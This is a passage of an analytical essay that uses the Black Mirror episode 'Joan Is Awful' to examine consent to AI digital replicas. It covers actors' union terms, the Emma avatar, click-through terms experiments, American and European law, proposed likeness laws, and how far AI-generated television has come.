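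The phrase "reasonably specific" is another weak point. Tara Aaron-Stelluto, an entertainment lawyer, asked in Backstage whether it would let studios completely change a replica's purpose in the name of editorial discretion. The union is confident that arbitrators would demand a specific description, and says a studio must ask for consent again if its plans change. Films change during editing, so requiring a description of every shot in advance would be unworkable. But until arbitrators rule on disputed descriptions, actors cannot know how much change they have consented to.

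The contract does not cover some work. On 9 November 2026 the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, an AI avatar that holds video conversations with the public. Emma has the face and voice of Courtney Goffney, a Californian actress and dancer who licensed her likeness to the company. In *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026), Goffney says she got the role through an audition and declines to explain how the company made the avatar.

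The film and television contract does not cover Emma, because a chat service is neither a film nor a programme. A different union agreement could have applied, but Goffney has not disclosed enough to tell. AB 2602 probably would not help a Californian performer much, because it applies only where the replica does work that the person would otherwise have done in person. It therefore offers less protection the more a replica does things no human could do. Emma and a second avatar had more than a million conversations in their first two weeks, which no actress could have done.

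Goffney did get some control by asking for it. She requested limits on what Emma could discuss, including politics, race and religion, according to Courquet-Lesaulnier's *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (2026). Nobody can describe a million unscripted conversations in advance, so a list of forbidden subjects is more useful here than a list of intended uses. Hayek could have asked Streamberry for similar limits, and a ban on depicting bodily functions would have ruled out the church scene.

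Goffney's consent does not settle every complaint about Emma. In *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, Jalloh (2026) accepts that Goffney agreed to license her face and was paid, but asks who at Nuance Labs decided that the product's patient, listening face should be a Black woman's, a question she could not answer for the company.

She still seems happy with the arrangement, and told Skinner that she finds people's exchanges with Emma "very hilarious". Other performers may also want this kind of work. Aaron-Stelluto suggests that Nicole Kidman might be better off letting a studio use an AI version of her and collecting the fee than sitting in a trailer for 17 hours a day. A replica could also let an actor earn money while ill or caring for a child, and a ban would remove that choice.

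The argument is strongest for stars, who can set their own price because their faces are hard to replace. An unknown actor gets the new minimum fee for an independently created replica only if a studio chooses her face over thousands of others. Kidman's replica could also play several parts at once, which would benefit her but could leave fewer roles for other actresses.

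## Whether a subscriber could sign away her life, and what AI television can do in 2026

No union bargained over Streamberry's terms for Joan, so her protection would have to come from contract and privacy law.

### The youareawful.com posters

Netflix promoted the sixth series by offering viewers a mild version of Joan's contract. At youareawful.com, visitors could upload a name and a photograph and get a poster for an "Is Awful" series about themselves. In return, according to Flicks' *What is Streamberry?*, they gave Netflix irrevocable permission to portray them anywhere in the world, using their "actual or simulated likeness", without paying them. Within a week of the episode's release, Netflix put some of the posters on British billboards, including "Madison Is Awful" in London. When LADbible asked for comment, a Netflix spokesperson referred it to "the Streamberry press office".

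Flicks concluded that users were giving away their image rights "in seeming perpetuity". The licence did last for ever, but it covered only material connected with "this Experience", meaning the promotion. Entrepreneur pointed out that the nine pages of terms did not let Netflix make a drama about anyone's life. Visitors also had to tick a box that made the marketing use very clear, according to the Miami Herald, so Madison could know the main part of the deal without reading the full terms. The word closest to Joan's contract is "simulated", which would have let Netflix generate new pictures of visitors for the campaign, a use few of them can have expected.

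The episode made some viewers curious about what they had already signed. Silverman (2023) reported in *Black Mirror's 'Joan Is Awful' Sparks Real-Life Worry Over Netflix's Terms* that Google searches for Netflix's terms and conditions spiked after the release.

### An experiment with a first-born child

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* describes the participants as undergraduates in a communications class. They could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and 74 per cent did.

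Participants could not skip the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal pace, but they spent an average of only 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network, and other clauses dealt with sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-three per cent of participants agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed these clauses. Since 7 per cent refused and only about 2 per cent noticed the clauses, most of those who refused must have had another reason.

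Students might read a mortgage more carefully than the terms of a website they join for a class, where they have little at stake. But signing up for a streaming service is much more like joining NameDrop. One participant complained that "its a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages". In a submission of the same name to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) concluded that shorter and simpler documents would not be enough, because people see any notice as an obstacle to what they came for.

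A newer experiment supports him. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent had to scroll to the end of the privacy policy and then take a six-question quiz, which required at least five correct answers to pass. The researchers tried six designs, some with highlighting, plain explanations or enforced pauses. Even with the most successful design, which added a slide show of the main points, only 41.7 per cent of parents passed at the first attempt. In the three designs that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3 per cent of those who failed consented.

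The request was imaginary, so the parents may have been more relaxed than usual. Still, the results weaken the advice to read the terms before signing, since most parents could not answer questions about a policy they had just scrolled through. Real terms are often harder to understand. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that the terms of 13 major platforms often demand university-level reading skills.

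### Joan's clause before an American court

American courts generally find that a customer has agreed to a contract, even without reading it, if the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and the customer clearly signalled agreement, such as by clicking a button beside a link to them. If Streamberry's sign-up page met both conditions, Joan has a contract. She could escape it at this stage only if the page was badly designed, for example if the link was in pale type and easy to miss.

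Joan has a much better chance of getting rid of the one clause, because a court can refuse to enforce a term that is *unconscionable*. In California, this requires some unfairness in how the customer came to agree, such as pressure or surprise, and some in the term itself, though a lot of one can make up for less of the other. Joan's inability to negotiate would not count for much, because hardly any consumer can negotiate and she was free to watch something else. The surprise would count for far more, because subscribers don't expect a streaming service to make a programme about them. The term itself is also extremely one-sided, since she gives up her whole private life, with no time limit, in exchange for a streaming subscription.

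The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, contains a rule that might fit even better. A standard term is not part of the contract if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had she known about the term. Not every state follows this rule. In a state that does, Streamberry would have to argue that it had no reason to believe Joan would refuse to be the subject of a series called "Joan Is Awful".

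Facebook once made a milder version of Streamberry's argument. It had turned users' "likes" into advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends. When users sued in *Fraley v. Facebook*, the company argued that they had consented through its terms. A federal judge in California declined to dismiss their right-of-publicity claim in 2011, and Facebook later settled for $20 million. The settlement left open whether the terms amounted to consent, but it suggests that companies take a risk when they treat a click as permission to sell someone's image.

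Joan might never reach a judge, because many online services require customers to take disputes to private arbitration. In 2024 Disney argued that a man whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant at its Florida resort could not sue it in court, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of Disney+. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry. An arbitrator, like a judge, could refuse to enforce Joan's clause, but the ruling would not bind Streamberry in disputes with its other subscribers.

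### Whether Streamberry needed her consent

Even if Joan gets the clause struck out, Streamberry can still argue that it never needed her permission. Film-makers often portray real people without asking them, and the First Amendment gives such portrayals wide protection.

The actress Olivia de Havilland sued the channel FX for portraying her without permission or payment in its drama *Feud: Bette and Joan* (2017), in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. She claimed that FX had violated her right of publicity and put her in a false light, the latter partly because the series showed her calling her sister a "bitch". In *de Havilland v. FX* (2018), the California Court of Appeal threw out the case. It held that a person portrayed in such a work, whether a film star or someone unknown, "does not own history" and cannot veto the portrayal. On the false-light claim, it found that the scenes would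 not seriously offend a reasonable viewer. As a public figure, de Havilland also had to show that FX knew its portrayal was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and she could not.

This weakens Joan's right of publicity claim. She could probably show that the series is about her even though it never uses her face. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes a case in which a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was hidden. The court left it to a jury to decide whether he was identifiable. Joan's name, job and hair would make her easier to recognise than him. But being recognisable did not help de Havilland, whose name FX used openly.

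Joan has a stronger claim over false statements. She is a private person, so in a defamation case she would generally need to prove only that Streamberry was careless. Streamberry presents the series as an account of her actual day but invents cruelty she never showed. It could hardly plead an honest mistake, because it records the real events and then changes them for the worse.

But Joan's worst losses came from the true parts of the show. Her fiancé left over a real kiss, and her employer fired her over real company secrets. To recover for those losses, she would have to sue Streamberry for how it obtained details of her private life and for broadcasting them. Many states allow claims for intrusion and for publishing private facts, although publishers can defend against the second by showing that the facts were of legitimate public interest. Streamberry's chief executive made that defense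 difficult by telling a journalist that the company chose Joan because she was so ordinary.

The First Amendment also protects storytelling much more strongly than secret recording. The clause matters again here because consent is a defence to intrusion, but even if the clause were valid, Joan could consent only for herself. California, for example, generally bans recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees, so Streamberry would need permission from Joan's therapist too. It might have that permission if the therapist also subscribes. An American court would therefore probably let Streamberry make some drama about Joan, but not bug her phone to get the material.

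### The European standard of consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard for consent than American contract law does. As Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?*, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person can withdraw it at any time. A company that uses personal data for several purposes needs consent for each.

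Joan's click would meet almost none of these conditions. She did not know about the series, and Streamberry did not ask for her consent to it separately from its ordinary streaming service. The standard would be higher for her therapy session and love life, because the GDPR requires explicit consent, or another special justification, for using data about health and sex life. She could also withdraw her consent on the first evening, and Streamberry would then need another legal ground to keep recording her.

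It is less clear whether she consented freely. Pistilli and Trevelin recount that Germany's competition authority ruled in 2019 that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making users accept data collection from other services and websites. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 July 2023, less than three weeks after "Joan Is Awful" came out, that users of even a dominant network can give valid consent. But the court also held that they must be able to refuse data processing the service does not need without giving up the service altogether. Streamberry does not need to film Joan's life to show her television, so it would have to offer her a subscription that did not involve making the series, perhaps for a fee.

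People often validly agree to give up some privacy, for instance on reality television. OneTrust, a company that sells privacy software, therefore oversimplifies when it says the lawyer in the episode is wrong because nobody can sign away basic human rights in a contract. Streamberry could also point to the exemptions that EU countries must provide for artistic expression, though these should help a company that dramatises an event more than one that records somebody's therapy for material.

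The GDPR is less useful against digital replicas. The law firm Macfarlanes warns that neither the EU version nor the British one gives people a clear way to stop a company from making or selling a copy of them. In March 2026 the UK government acknowledged the gap and said it would explore a new personality or digital replica right.

### New laws on likeness

Only about half of US states recognize a right of publicity, according to Bariach and colleagues. In *Joan Is Awful* (2024), Threatt uses the episode to argue for a federal law on personality rights. The main candidate is the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. It would cover all Americans, not only performers, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Online platforms would have to take down deepfakes that the person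 shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 (Manfredi 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*) by a unanimous vote (McDermott 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

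Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is one of the strongest state laws. It protects everyone's name, image and voice, and lets people sue companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorised copies. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice, with exceptions for satire and parody.

All of these laws would do more for Hayek than for Joan. The series shows Joan's life with somebody else's face and voice, so it contains no digital imitation of her to take down. The laws would help her only if Streamberry had generated Joan herself, and even then the company would cite the terms she signed as permission. Lawmakers can limit such permissions. The version of NO FAKES introduced in 2025 would have capped a living adult's licence at ten years. It would also have required a signed document with a reasonably specific description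 of the uses, a requirement Joan's terms would not have met.

*Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that NO FAKES ignores the real privacy harms of AI replicas and adds another layer of internet censorship. Joan's case supports the first point, because she needs a law against the recording. But the bill would still help a private person whose face appears in a fake video, and the Foundation's objection includes no other way for that person to get the video removed.

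### Consent to what nobody has imagined

Perhaps no wording could have made Joan's clause fair. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people can consent to the first use of their data but cannot meaningfully consent to everything a generative system might later make from it. A voice actor may agree to let software use his voice to narrate audiobooks, but the same software could then use it for hate speech or political endorsements. He cannot consider every such use in advance because the possibilities are unlimited.

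Withdrawing consent later is also difficult, because a trained model keeps traces of his recordings that engineers cannot easily remove. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a person who consents may allow others to create versions of her that change how people treat her and so limit her later choices. This describes Joan well, since she consented with one click and lost a job and a relationship as a result.

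The best reply is that people often consent to things they cannot picture. Someone who agrees to appear in a documentary has not seen the final edit, and a patient may let a surgeon deal with any problem found during an operation. They know what kind of thing they are agreeing to and roughly what its limits are. Consent to a generated copy can work the same way if the person sets limits, as Courtney Goffney did when she kept her avatar off politics and religion.

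Pistilli and Trevelin themselves point towards this answer near the end of their chapter. They cite the researcher Catherine Flick, who treats consent as a "waiver of normative expectations". On this view, people expect others to treat them in certain ways, and consent waives particular expectations while the rest remain. By joining Streamberry, Joan waives the expectation that the company will not keep a record of what she watches. She still expects it to leave her therapy sessions alone, and she cannot waive that expectation through small print she never noticed.

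I think the reply refutes the claim that nobody can consent to a generative system's output. It does not justify Joan's clause, which has no limits. It also only partly solves the problem of withdrawing consent, because Streamberry could stop making new episodes as soon as Joan objected but could not make her friends forget the ones they had seen.

### How close the technology is

OpenAI's Sora app, released in September 2025, let users record their face and voice once and then appear in short generated videos. Users decided who else could use their likeness, and could later withdraw permission or remove a video. This gave them more control over their copies than Streamberry gives a film star in the episode. OpenAI had to rename the feature, originally called "cameo", after the celebrity video company Cameo sued. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

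AI can now generate video as long as a television episode, though the quality varies greatly. *No Big Deal*, a sitcom about inept investors, appeared on YouTube in September 2026. Andrew Dickinson, a former start-up investor, wrote the script, and AI generated everything on screen, including the actors. West-Knights, in *AI television is here. And it sucks*, thought the script passable and blamed the performances for their "uncanny smoothness" and flat delivery. Pearl (2026), in *British Sitcom Episode Is Fully AI-Generated, Sucks*, also disliked the waxy faces but thought the script had not been ready for any kind of production. If Pearl is right, the show would have been bad even with human actors, so it is a poor test of the technology.

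Matt Brittin, the BBC's director general, was much kinder about a second example. He said in September 2026 that somebody had sent him a 50-minute episode of *Doctor Who* made entirely with AI, and that it was "pretty good", though "it's not going to replace humans" (Eddy, 2026, *'Doctor Who' Has Entered the AI Debate in an Alarming Way*). Brittin used to run Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so he may be more favourable to AI than most viewers. Eddy does not report who made the episode, how long it took or how much of the work people did, so it is unclear how close it comes to Streamberry's machine.

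Viewers do not always insist on quality. West-Knights reports that AI-generated performers already appear in microdramas, very short serials for phones, and that a TikTok series in the style of *Love Island*, with half-human, half-fruit characters, was hugely popular.

Personalised drama exists in a simpler form. Fable, a San Francisco company, has developed Showrunner, a service that generates animated scenes from a user's written instructions. The user has to supply the idea, whereas Streamberry takes it from Joan's day without asking her.

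There is no public evidence that anyone has built the complete system, which would record a person's day, find a story in it and deliver an hour of convincing drama with famous faces by the evening. Most of the separate steps are possible. Phones can record conversations, language models can turn a transcript into a script, and video models can generate the scenes. The difficulty is doing all of this every day, at a quality that people would choose to watch, with nobody to correct the mistakes. *No Big Deal* was made with a human writer and help from a production studio, but one character's French accent was still inconsistent over 25 minutes.
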